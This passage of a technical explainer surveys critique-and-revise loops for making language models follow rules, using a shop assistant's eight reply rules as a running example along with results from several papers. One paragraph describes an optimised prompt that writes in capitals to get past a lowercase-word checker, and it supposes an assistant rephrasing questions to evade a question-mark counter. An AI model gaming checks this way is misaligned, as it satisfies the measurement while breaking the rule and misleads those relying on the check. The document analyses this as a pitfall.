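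For Replace and Add, the model reads three training examples, including its own reasoning and the correct answers, and proposes a new instruction. If the new version does better on those three, the program scores it on a larger calibration set. For Split, the program compares the proposals on a small batch and scores the best one on the same calibration set. It keeps a version unless another does at least as well on every calibration example and better on at least one. At the end, it picks the version with the highest average score and undoes any final changes that didn't improve the score. The resulting prompts stay fixed for every new input.

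Zhou and Cheng compared the result with a fixed Self-Refine loop on five benchmarks. The adapted steps had the higher average with both models, at 51.2 against 46.5 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 49.0 against 44.6 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. On IFBench, the benchmark closest to the shop's problem because it tests rules that a program can check, the two methods tied:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Calls per answer | GPT-4.1 mini | Calls per answer |
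|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 38.7% | 1 | 37.3% | 1 |
| Fixed Self-Refine loop | 47.7% | Up to 7 | 42.3% | Up to 7 |
| Adapted steps | 47.7% | 2 | 42.3% | 3 |

The benefit for rule following was fewer calls rather than higher accuracy. The search takes up to 20 attempts and needs examples with known scores, so it would suit a shop with many conversations and stable rules better than one still changing its rules every week.

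For Qwen on IFBench, the search found steps for planning and then writing an answer, with no critique of a draft. The first prompt tells the model to list every rule, identify conflicts and plan how to resolve them, but not to write the answer yet. The second tells it to write the answer from that plan. In the shop, the model could use the first call to work out that Dana is upset and wants a refund, and that the order's age is still unknown. This might help with conditional rules, but Zhou and Cheng didn't test those separately.

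The learned prompt also includes tricks, such as writing in capitals to get around a limit on lowercase words. The search favors whatever raises the benchmark score, and a checker that counts lowercase words accepts a reply in capitals. If the shop's owner ran the same search with a program that counts question marks, the assistant could learn to phrase its questions as requests, which the program wouldn't count.

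## Checking rule by rule with separate critics and programs

A critic that reads a whole list of rules at once can overlook one. In Madaan and colleagues' worked example, the critique didn't mention that the word "animal" was missing. Several newer methods therefore split the instruction into single rules, check each one separately and revise only what failed. The developer can then choose a suitable check for each rule. For the shop's reply, a program can count the words while a language model decides whether the reply acknowledges Dana's complaint.

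### Draft, decompose, critique, refine

Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Its prompt contains the user's instruction and a reminder to follow all the constraints.
2. A decomposer, which can be the same model, lists the rules in the instruction.
3. A critic judges the draft against each rule separately. If every rule passes, the program returns the draft.
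4. Otherwise the model rewrites the draft, using the critic's note on which rules failed. The loop then goes back to step 3, for up to ten rounds.

Drafts that pass need no revision, so the loop rewrote only about a quarter of the answers.

RealInstruct, the benchmark built to test the loop, uses requests that people had sent to AI assistants. Its test set has 302 requests with 1,055 rules, and GPT-4-Turbo judges whether a response follows each rule. GPT-4 missed at least one rule in over 21 percent of the requests. One person wanted a funny Twitter post with no hashtags, and all four models in the example added them anyway. A program could have caught that by searching for "#", but most real rules are harder to check. Only 6.3 percent of the rules in RealInstruct belong to any of the 25 types in IFEval, so ready-made programs would cover few of them.

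Ferraz and colleagues ran the loop on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and varied who listed the rules and who criticised the draft. The "trained Mistral" in the table is a copy they trained to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts and reasoning. The scores are all-rules accuracy.

| List of rules | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | None | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| None (Self-Refine) | Mistral | 77.2% | 59.5% |
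| Mistral's own | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral's own | Trained Mistral | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Verified by people | Mistral | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Verified by people | Trained Mistral | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Verified by people | GPT-4 | Not tested | 68.2% |
| Verified by people | GPT-4-Turbo (RealInstruct) or a program (IFEval) | 93.7% | 80.4% |

The paper attributes its headline gains of 7.3 percent on RealInstruct and 8.0 percent on IFEval to "weak feedback". These are relative gains, equal to 5.6 and 4.8 percentage points, and they come from the trained critic with a verified list of rules. With Mistral's own list, the relative gains were 4.8 and 1.2 percent. All the loop's scores are for whichever number of rounds did best on the test, which inflates them slightly.

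The strongest feedback raised the scores by 22.0 and 33.8 percent. Mistral did all the rewriting in every version of the loop, so it could fix many more faults than it could find, and the critic was what limited the scores. The IFEval figure is better evidence for this because a program can check whether an answer follows those rules. On RealInstruct, GPT-4-Turbo was both the strongest critic and the judge of the final answers, so the 93.7 percent partly measures how well Mistral adapted its answers to that judge.

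In a further test that supports the same conclusion, Mistral wrote new drafts with different prompts and settings until the critic approved one, instead of revising a faulty draft. With the strongest critics, this worked about as well as revising, at 92.8 and 81.7 percent. When Mistral was its own critic, writing new drafts gave no gain, even with a verified list. A developer with limited time should therefore improve the critic before the revision prompt.

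### Why separate checks help

A critic can be more accurate when it judges each rule separately. Ferraz and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge 982 rules, either all the rules for an answer together or one at a time, with reasoning before the verdicts in both cases. They scored how well it found broken rules on a scale where 100 means no missed faults and no false alarms. Judging the rules separately raised the score from 48.5 to 65.5 and doubled the cost of the test from about $4 to $8.

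Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, separate the benefit of splitting from the benefit of using programs. In their system, a model lists the rules and writes a logical formula that relates them, such as "if A, then B". It then writes code to check the rules that code can settle, and a model judges the rest. A logic solver combines the verdicts. They tested it with GPT-4.1 on 820 answers, of which 429 broke at least one rule:

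| Method | Faulty answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One model judges the whole answer | 347 | 2 |
| Rules split, a model judges each | 81 | 49 |
| Rules split, code checks what it can | 23 | 18 |

Checking each rule separately removed most of the wrong acceptances, but it also made the system reject more good answers. Adding code reduced both kinds of error. All 23 remaining wrong acceptances occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the answer while copying it into the checker, and the altered text passed. Developers can avoid this by having ordinary software pass the saved draft to the checker.

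*Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025) presents Re5, a method that groups rules by kind, with separate evaluators for format, numbers of items, length, and content such as required or banned words. Each evaluator is the same Llama model with a different prompt containing scoring criteria and examples. Only the length evaluator also uses a program, which counts the characters before the model judges whether the count is within the limit. Park leaves other counts to the model because the numbers are usually small and each kind of item would need its own program.

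Revising an answer to follow rules can make it worse overall. When Ferraz and colleagues had a model compare the revised IFEval answers with the originals for general quality, it preferred the original in 30.9 percent of cases and the revision in 18.2 percent, even with the trained critic and a verified list. To guard against this, Re5 checks each draft for repetition and garbled structure before it checks the rules, and another evaluator checks whether the answer still does the task. Its refiner changes only the faulty parts, because Park found that rewriting the whole answer often broke rules that the earlier draft had kept.

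When Park replaced the separate evaluators with a single prompt, the share of evaluations from which the software could read a score fell from 97.3 to 52.7 percent. This share doesn't measure whether the scores were right. The revised answers also won fewer comparisons with the originals, 48.1 percent instead of 65.8 percent. Park counted only revisions whose rule scores had improved, so both win rates probably overstate the quality of a typical revision.

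### A tool and past repairs for each rule

Language models are particularly unreliable at checking length. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-Verify-Refine*, begin with an example of a model miscounting the words in its own response. If the shop's critic counts 55 words in a 65-word reply, the loop will stop with the reply still too long. Divide-Verify-Refine gives such checks to outside tools:

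1. The model splits the instruction into single rules.
2. For each rule, it picks one of 21 tools and fills in the details, such as "four bullet points".
3. Each tool either passes the draft or returns a sentence that explains the fault and the repair. For example, the response has two bullet points and needs two more.
4. The model repairs one broken rule. Its prompt includes up to eight past repairs of the same kind of rule.
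5. If the tool for that rule passes the new draft, the program keeps the draft and stores the repair as a future example. The tools then check every rule again.

The loop ends when every rule passes or five attempts in a row have failed. The store of past repairs is useful because different rules need different changes, such as cutting a reply that is too long or adding a missing keyword. Most of the tools are short programs, and small pre-trained classifiers can check topic and sentiment. GPT-4o wrote programs for all 21 kinds of rule, and all worked correctly except one that mishandled a blank title.

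Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 instructions with one to six rules each. They also adapted several older methods to the task, and these differ mainly in what the model learns about its faulty draft. This table gives all-rules accuracy with six rules:

| Method | What the model learns | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass prompting | Nothing | 25.3% | 6.3% |
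| Reflexion | Its own opinion of the draft | 25.7% | 5.8% |
| ReAct | Whether the draft passed | 37.2% | 10.7% |
| CRITIC | Which rules failed | 43.2% | 18.1% |
| Divide-Verify-Refine, store empty at the start | What is wrong and how to fix it, with past repairs | 49.2% | 23.6% |
| Divide-Verify-Refine, store filled beforehand | The same | 49.6% | 23.4% |

More specific feedback gave better results for both models. Filling the store in advance made almost no difference, so a developer could start with an empty one. The method doubled Llama's score and more than tripled Mistral's, but half of Llama's answers still broke at least one of the six rules. In a small test with six rules per instruction, it also raised Mistral's average time per answer from 6 to 34 seconds.

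The gain was especially large when the tool could pinpoint the error. Mistral followed a rule against commas 24 percent of the time in a single pass and 73 percent with the loop, which identified the position of each comma.

Su and colleagues saw the same pattern in nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. It corrected all nine answers within five rounds when told which rule it had broken and how. When told only that an answer had failed, it still hadn't corrected three of the nine after 15 rounds.

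### Keeping the decision outside the model

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (September 2026), Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues use code to decide whether to accept a revision, and the model only writes and edits. A loop can have good checks and still leave that decision to a model.

Their task is to produce reading passages at a chosen difficulty. Code estimates the US school grade of a passage by averaging four standard readability formulas, then compares the average with a target range, such as grades 8 to 10. If the passage is outside the range, the code chooses whether the model should replace words, restructure sentences or do both. It accepts the edit only if the passage reaches the range or moves closer to its centre, and only if enough of the original content survives:

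$$\text{fidelity} = 0.45R_e + 0.35R_n + 0.20R_k$$

Here $R_e$, $R_n$ and $R_k$ are the shares of the original's names, numbers and keywords that remain in the edited version. The score must be at least 0.72. An edit that keeps every keyword but loses half the names and half the numbers scores 0.60, so the code rejects it and tries another kind of edit. The loop allows five rounds.

Depending on the model, 21.1 to 31.6 percent of passages written from a single prompt fell in the target range. The loop succeeded 92.5 to 98.8 percent of the time and needed fewer than two rounds on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single prompt had to write a new passage while the loop started from an existing one.

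The loop also edits passages to improve the same score that is used to measure success. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result almost tautological as evidence about difficulty, since no reader judged whether the passages were easier. This objection doesn't apply to the shop's word limit, because a reply that the program counts as 58 words does keep the rule. It would apply if the program counted question marks instead of questions.

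The content check also has a gap. It detects a missing number, but it would pass an edit that changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent." In the shop, the equivalent check would test the other seven rules. When the assistant shortens a reply, the code should accept the new version only if it still asks for the order number and acknowledges the complaint.

### A checklist for the shop

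The table below lists a check for each of the shop's rules. The last column shows the results for the faulty first draft from the earlier example, which asked Dana when she bought the kettle and what her order number was, then promised her a new kettle by Friday.

| Rule | Check | "Does not apply" if | Draft to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 60 words | A program counts the words | Never | Kept (36 words) |
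| 2. Name only in the first greeting | A program looks for the name and knows which reply this is | The shop doesn't know the name | Kept |
| 3. Refund: ask for the order number | A model judges whether the customer mentioned a refund, then whether the reply asks for the number | Nobody mentioned a refund, or the customer has given the number | Kept |
| 4. Over 30 days: offer store credit | A program works out the order's age, then a model reads the offer | The order is recent, or its age is still unknown | Does not apply |
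| 5. No delivery date | A program marks dates and weekdays, and a model reads the whole reply | Never | Broken |
| 6. One question at most | A model counts the requests for information | Never | Broken |
| 7. Customer's language | A language-detection program compares the two messages | Never | Kept |
| 8. Upset: acknowledge the complaint | A model judges the customer's mood, then the reply | The customer isn't upset | Kept |

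Rule 5 needs both a program and a model. A search for dates misses some promises and picks up harmless phrases such as "the kettle you bought on Friday", so the program can only flag suspicious words for the model to check. Rule 6 needs a model because a count of question marks would have passed Dana's draft.

For this draft, rules 3, 5, 6 and 8 need a model to check them. Separate critics can run at the same time, so four calls take little longer than one, though they cost more. The refiner then receives two faults to fix and a list of the rules the draft already follows.

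Checking a conditional rule takes two questions, first whether the condition holds and then whether the requirement is met, and Qi and colleagues wrote their checks this way. Benchmarks differ in what they record when the condition doesn't hold. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a paper on memory in AI agents, has its judge choose between "applied", "violated" and "n/a". *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, instead tells its judge to count a conditional rule as satisfied if its condition clearly isn't met.

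*ANCHOR*'s approach is logically correct, because "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. In a loop, both approaches lead to the same action, since neither triggers a revision. But a separate "does not apply" verdict is better for the shop because it makes mistakes easier to find. If the log shows "does not apply" for the refund rule after Dana has written "I want my money back", the owner knows that the critic misread the condition. If the log shows only "satisfied", the owner can't tell whether the reply asked for her order number.

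The owner should also record why a rule didn't apply. If an order is recent, the assistant can ignore the store-credit rule for the rest of that request, but if the order's age is unknown, the program has to check again as soon as Dana sends her order number. These records won't show whether the assistant demands an order number from someone asking about opening hours, so that needs a separate check.

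### Missed and invented rules

If the list of rules is wrong, even a perfect critic will check the wrong things. Suppose a model splits the shop's prompt into rules and leaves out the ban on delivery dates. The critic never looks for dates, and the loop approves a reply that promises the kettle by Friday. The refiner might even add such a promise while fixing something else.

An invented rule can damage a good reply. If the model shortens the refund rule to "Ask for the order number", the critic will object to every reply that doesn't ask for one. When a customer asks for the opening hours, the loop will add a pointless request for an order number to a correct answer. The revised reply will pass every check, so the log will show a success.

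Models often make mistakes when they split a request into separate rules. Ferraz and colleagues used GPT-4 to split up the requests in RealInstruct, then reviewed the 302 in the test set by hand and had to correct or rewrite 42.4 percent of the results. Their instructions for reviewers mention rules the model missed, rules it made up, and unrelated requirements it left together as one rule. The errors also affected the final answers. With the trained critic, the loop raised Mistral's IFEval score by 4.8 points when people had verified the list of rules and by 0.7 points when Mistral wrote it.

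A draft's fault disappears only if the list includes the rule, the critic notices the fault and the refiner repairs it. If these happen with probabilities $d$, $c$ and $r$, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, then

$$P(\text{fault repaired}) = d \times c \times r$$

In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B selected 87.5 percent of the tools it needed. If those tools caught every fault they checked for and the model repaired 90 percent of the faults they caught, the loop would repair about 79 percent of all faults. Better tools couldn't raise that figure, because the model would never run the other 12.5 percent of checks. The four models tested chose exactly the right set of tools for 53 to 86 percent of instructions, and they omitted a necessary tool more often than they added a wrong one.

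A model can also list a rule correctly and then choose the wrong kind of check. In Su and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini listed all the rules correctly for 734 of the 820 instructions. But for 508 instructions, it chose wrongly between code and a model for checking at least one rule. For example, it checked a rule about the topic with a program that searched for the word "education". On a scale where 100 is perfect, the system scored 37.3 with this model, compared with 66.6 when the same model judged the whole answer. Splitting the rules can therefore make checking worse if a weak model does the splitting.

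Even an inaccurate tool may be better than none. Zhang and colleagues added random errors, typically of about 20 words, to their word counter. The share of answers that kept to the word limit fell from 88.0 to 81.5 percent, still well above the 68.2 percent without the loop.

The shop can avoid most of these problems because its rules rarely change. The owner can split them once, check the list by hand and use it for every conversation. It's worth testing the list with eight replies, each written to break a different rule, to see whether the right check flags each one. The assistant would need to identify new rules during a conversation only when customers add their own, such as "answer in one sentence".

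### Rules that depend on each other

Even when rules can be checked separately, the assistant may not be able to satisfy them separately. Ferraz and colleagues point out that rules on length and style apply to the whole text. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Branch-Solve-Merge that treats all rules as separable, writing one answer for each rule and then merging the answers. Given six rules, Llama 3.1 8B followed all of them 24.1 percent of the time with this method, slightly less often than with a single prompt.

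Repairing one rule at a time can also undo an earlier repair. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the rules are independent, and they give the example of a response that needs four bullet points with two sentences in each. If the model first corrects the number of sentences and then adds a bullet point, the new one may have only one sentence.

Their algorithm could also loop forever, because it accepts a repair as soon as the tool for that rule passes, even if the repair breaks another rule. In the earlier example, one repair could add an apology that takes the 58-word reply to 66 words, and the next could remove the apology to get back under 60. Each repair passes its own test, which resets the limit of five attempts, so that limit would not end the loop. A limit on the total number of rounds would prevent this.

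A stricter acceptance test would prevent the cycle. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models judge instruction following, ranks one answer above another only if it keeps every rule the other keeps and at least one more. If the shop's program accepted revisions on the same basis, it would reject both the 66-word reply and any later version that dropped the apology. Each accepted revision would keep at least one more rule than the version before it, so the program could accept at most eight revisions. However, it would also reject a revision that removed a promised delivery date but ran slightly over the word limit. The owner could make an exception for serious rules, or have the refiner fix both faults at once.

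Separate critics can also give conflicting advice. For Dana's first message, the refund critic may recommend asking for the order number, and the store-credit critic may recommend asking for the date of purchase. A refiner that follows both will break the one-question rule.

One remedy is to show each critic the other rules. *IF-CRITIC* (2025), a project to train a critic model, tells human annotators to judge each rule in the context of the complete instruction. This may work less well for language models. Park found that a model that sees all the rules may judge the others too, even when the prompt asks about only one. A reasonable compromise is to show each critic only the rules that affect its own. The store-credit critic needs the refund rule and the question limit, but not the rule about the customer's language.

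The program can also order the checks by their dependencies. In the shop example, it should skip the store-credit check until Dana has sent her order number, then look up the purchase date itself. The assistant never has to ask her for the date, and the two critics don't give conflicting feedback.

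## When the critique is wrong and revision does harm

A critic can overlook a broken rule, which leaves the draft no worse. It can also raise a false alarm, reporting a broken rule when the draft follows it, which leads the refiner to change text that needed no change. Suppose the shop's assistant writes a 57-word reply that begins "I'm sorry your kettle arrived broken", and the critic reports that it doesn't acknowledge the complaint. The refiner adds a second apology, which takes the reply over its 60-word limit. In a 25-word reply, the second apology would only have been repetitive.

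### When a round of revision pays

A round of revision helps if it repairs more rules than it breaks. The following model is only an illustration. Let $p$ be the per-rule accuracy of the first draft, $r$ the share of broken rules that the critic catches, and $x$ the share of those that the refiner repairs. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of kept rules that the critic reports as broken, and $b$ the chance that a false alarm leads the refiner to break a kept rule. The new per-rule accuracy is

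$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r\,x - p\,f\,b$$

Suppose the first draft follows 90 percent of the rules, the critic catches 60 percent of the broken ones, the refiner repairs 80 percent of those, and half of all false alarms lead the refiner to break a rule the draft had followed. Repairs add $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.048$ to accuracy. If the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, newly broken rules subtract $0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.0225$, so accuracy rises to about 0.926. The last column below assumes ten independent rules.

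| False-alarm rate | Per-rule accuracy after one round | All ten rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 90% | 35% |
| 0% | 94.8% | 59% |
| 5% | 92.6% | 46% |
| 15% | 88.1% | 28% |

The round breaks even when $f = (1-p)rx/(pb)$, which is about 11 percent here. This threshold falls quickly as the first draft improves. The next table keeps $r$, $x$ and $b$ the same and varies only the draft:

| Per-rule accuracy of first draft | Highest harmless false-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are genuine if the rate is 5% |
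|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 75% |
| 90% | 11% | 57% |
| 95% | 5% | 39% |
| 99% | 1% | 11% |

A better first draft therefore needs a more precise critic. The same critic that improves a weak model's drafts can make a strong model's drafts worse, because they contain fewer faults to find and more correctly followed rules to misjudge. An owner who switches the shop to a better model should check whether the existing revision loop still helps.

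The model leaves out the damage that correct critiques can cause, such as when adding a necessary apology takes a reply over the word limit. It also treats $r$ and $f$ as if they varied separately, although a stricter critic usually raises both.

### The same trade-off in real models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived a general version of this formula for whole answers:

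$$\text{Acc}_2 = \text{Acc}_1 \times CL + (1-\text{Acc}_1) \times CS$$

$\text{Acc}_1$ and $\text{Acc}_2$ are the accuracies before and after revision. The confidence level $CL$ is the share of right answers that stay right, which corresponds to $1 - fb$ above, and the critique score $CS$ is the share of wrong answers that become right, or $rx$. They measured both for 11 models by asking each question a second time. Three of the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how a stronger model can lose by revising:

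| Model | First answers right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 95.6% | 33.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 92.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed the smallest share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so many right answers that it lost 3.0 points this way and gained only 1.5 from corrections. Even if it had fixed wrong answers as often as Llama did, its gains would only just have matched its losses.

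A harsher prompt doesn't solve this. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B one prompt that encouraged it to trust its answer and another that told it to look for errors. Averaged over three tasks, the model kept 96.2 percent of its right answers and fixed 14.6 percent of its wrong ones with the first prompt. With the second, it kept only 67.8 percent but fixed 48.7 percent. According to the formula, the error-hunting prompt would therefore help only if fewer than about 60 percent of first answers were right, while the trusting prompt would help up to about 79 percent. A shop whose assistant already follows most rules should be wary of telling its critic to "find the problems in this reply", because that wording implies there are some.

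### Where failed revisions go wrong

The formula treats the critic and refiner separately, but a bad critique can also lower $x$, the share of detected faults that the refiner repairs. Madaan and colleagues read 70 cases from their code and mathematics tasks, half successes and half failures. The critique misidentified the error's location in 33 percent of the failures and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61 percent. The refiner mishandled good advice in only 6 percent, or about two cases.

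In 33 percent of the successes, the critique was partly wrong and the refiner still fixed the problem. So the refiner doesn't always follow a bad critique, which is one reason to set $b$ below 1.

These proportions probably don't carry over to the shop. When a critic notices that a reply asks two questions, the fix is fairly obvious, but a critic can notice that a program is slow without knowing how to speed it up. Unsuitable fixes should be rarer in the shop, except where rules conflict. The refiner's 6 percent may also be too optimistic for rules about length, since several small models in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* usually missed exact word counts despite perfect feedback.

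### The case against self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, made the best-known case against self-refinement in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one to begin with. They argue that a well-trained model with a good prompt already gives about the best answer it can. Asking it to review that answer adds no information about the problem and may bias it towards changing the answer.

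They tested this with three calls per round: answer the question, review the answer, and answer again using the review. Earlier studies had reported large gains from such loops, but those loops had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran the loop both ways:

| Model and task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Loop stopped by the correct answer |
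|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Stopping the loop as soon as an answer is right sets the false-alarm rate to zero. Only wrong answers are then changed, so the score can't fall. Without this stopping rule, every model lost accuracy. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and Huang and colleagues think the wrong options looked plausible enough that asking GPT-3.5 to reconsider pushed it towards one of them.

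Some of the smaller drops could be chance, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per task. GPT-3.5's steep drop on common sense and Llama 2's fall from 62.0 to 36.5 percent in mathematics are too large to be chance. Rewording the review prompt changed the size of the losses, but none of the three wordings tested on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 produced a gain.

Their test of required words matters more for the shop, because it concerns rules instead of reasoning. Madaan and colleagues' loop had raised ChatGPT's score on this task from 44 to 67 percent. Huang and colleagues noticed that the drafting prompt never clearly told the model to include every word, while the critique prompt asked about missing ones. They added that requirement to the drafting prompt, and a newer version of the same model scored 81.8 percent in a single pass. Running the original loop on those better drafts lowered the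 score to 75.1 percent.

Much of the original gain could therefore have come from telling the model the rule late. The result also fits the formula, since a better draft left the same critic with less to repair. But it doesn't show that every loop would fail on those drafts, because Huang and colleagues reused the old critique prompt, and the worked example in that prompt misses a word. The shop's owner should at least put all eight rules in the drafting prompt before adding a critic.

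Using several models as critics doesn't avoid the problem either. In a replication of a method in which three copies of ChatGPT debate their answers, two rounds of debate used nine responses and scored 83.0 percent on school mathematics. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. A support desk can't easily choose replies this way, because two good replies to Dana will rarely match word for word, so there is no simple way to count which reply is most common.

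### Can a model pick its own best answer?

A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones has little basis for critiquing them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this ability separately from revision by having each model write several answers to a question and choose the best. They then compared the chosen answer's score with that of one picked at random.

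Across 14 models and four kinds of task, choosing an answer was reliably better than picking one at random in only two combinations of model and task, both on trivia. Choosing made Llama 2 70B's chat version worse at school mathematics, where its accuracy fell from 42.5 percent with random picks to 36.6 percent. Stronger models did slightly better, but GPT-4 Turbo only improved from 93.6 to 94.3 percent. On the instruction-following test, no model gained more than 0.2 points out of 10.

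When a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, choosing among them can't change its score. This must be common for a model as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo, so the small gains for strong models are weak evidence about how well those models judge answers. The losses among weaker models are more informative, because picking at random would not have lowered their scores on average.

Jiang and colleagues also made the choice easier by replacing the wrong candidates with obviously wrong ones. For trivia, they used the correct answer to a different question, and for mathematics, they multiplied or divided the wrong number by 100. Every model then chose better in mathematics, and on trivia the models' choices were much more accurate than random picks. Models can therefore judge their options when the errors are obvious enough.

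In a rerun of Madaan and colleagues' loop on the required-words task, the model often just extended its previous sentence, round after round, and frequently ignored the critique. The score kept rising anyway, since the task doesn't penalise length. In the shop, the same habit would break the 60-word limit. When models were asked to compare a revised text with the previous version, they chose the revision 54.7 percent of the time on required words and 46.5 percent on acronyms, both close to chance.

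### Checking a listed rule

The usual reply is that following rules differs from solving problems. According to the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), work on self-refinement rests on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. That is more plausible for most of the shop's rules than for mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues limit their own claim to reasoning, and suggest that models may be able to judge whether a reply is inappropriate even if they can't find a flaw in their own logic.

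Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested the reply on newer models. One of their tasks, known as SAT, gives the model a list of logical clauses and asks it to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the clauses in turn. It closely resembles a prompt with many rules, including the all-or-nothing scoring. They compared it with hard reasoning puzzles and with expert-level exam questions. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with the middle columns worked out from their counts of changed answers:

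| Task | First answers right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles, open answer | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 31.9% |
| Reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Expert exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

All five models improved on SAT, and none changed more than a few of its right answers to wrong ones. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which started at 97 percent, reached 100. The formula predicts this for a critic that rarely flags a right answer as wrong, since such a critic can do little harm however good the draft is.

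The last row shows that a small gain in the final score doesn't mean the loop is working. Haiku dropped about three-quarters of its right answers on the expert exam and still scored 2.5 points higher, because 89 percent of its first answers were wrong and almost any changes would produce a few right ones.

Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy the answers in each puzzle category were to check. Categories with more checkable answers gained more from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Gains also correlated with how much reasoning a category needed, at 0.54, so checkability isn't the only factor. They didn't compare revision with letting the model try again from scratch, so part of the SAT gain may come from making a second attempt rather than from checking the first.

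Results from small models undermine the reply. Zhang and colleagues gave three small models a response and a single rule, and asked whether the response followed the rule. The models were right between 53.1 and 56.8 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. If half of those responses had broken their rule, Llama 3.1 8B's 55.7 percent would mean it flagged broken rules only about 11 percentage points more often than kept ones. In the formula above, a critic with $r = 0.6$ and $f = 0.49$ would lower per-rule accuracy from 90 to about 73 percent.

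Asking the same model to reflect on its drafts left its score almost unchanged, so either it approved most drafts or its revisions seldom did damage. In Ferraz and colleagues' tests on real user requests, however, Mistral 7B did slightly worse with a loop in which it listed the rules and criticised its own drafts than with no loop. A model that can't count words can't reliably check a word limit, even though such a rule is easy to check in principle.

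### Mistakes in a model's own words

A model may be able to recognize a mistake but fail to correct it because it appears in the model's own answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either at the start of the model's answer, which the model then had to continue, or in the user's message. A model ended its answer after the planted statement that 1 + 1 is 3, but objected and gave the right answer when the user wrote the same thing.

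Tsui measures the gap, called the blind spot, as

$$1 - \frac{\text{share corrected when the error is in the model's answer}}{\text{share corrected when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that corrects 80 percent of users' errors but 28 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent, because its correction rate is 65 percent lower for its own errors. The average blind spot over the 14 models tested, none of which were reasoning models, was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller one, at 41.4 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3 percent, so most of these models could correct the errors once prompted to reconsider.

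This is a reason for developers to send the draft to the critic in a separate call, as text to be judged, rather than ask the model to correct itself as it writes. Self-Refine already works this way. The benefit may be modest, though. Tsui planted most of the errors, and many were trivial. When models saw real mistakes that they had made and left uncorrected, presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Every item also contains an error, so the test doesn't measure how often models object to a correct answer.

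### What reasoning models change

Reasoning models seem less likely to make their answers worse when they revise. In Lee and colleagues' test with no guidance, 20 of the 34 models scored lower after four revisions, though none by more than 2.5 points. Nine of the 11 proprietary reasoning models gained, by up to 2.6 points. The best evidence that reasoning is responsible is that the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B gained 1.4 points, while the non-reasoning version lost 1.6.

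A nearly unchanged overall score can hide many changes in both directions. DeepSeek-R1's first revision changed little. Its second broke about 43 percent of the checklist items it had been satisfying and fixed about 14 percent of those it had been failing. The share of answers that satisfied every item hardly changed, so the newly broken items must have been mostly in answers that already failed other items.

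So Huang and colleagues' main claim has held up fairly well for revision without guidance, although collapses like GPT-3.5's don't appear among the newer models. Lee and colleagues' much better results with the whole checklist seem to support the reply, but the support is weakened because, for most problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer, so some items probably revealed part of the solution. The shop's list of rules contains no such hints. Stav and colleagues' SAT result is a cleaner test, since the model had every clause from the start and was given no new information before revising.

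### Acting on fewer alarms

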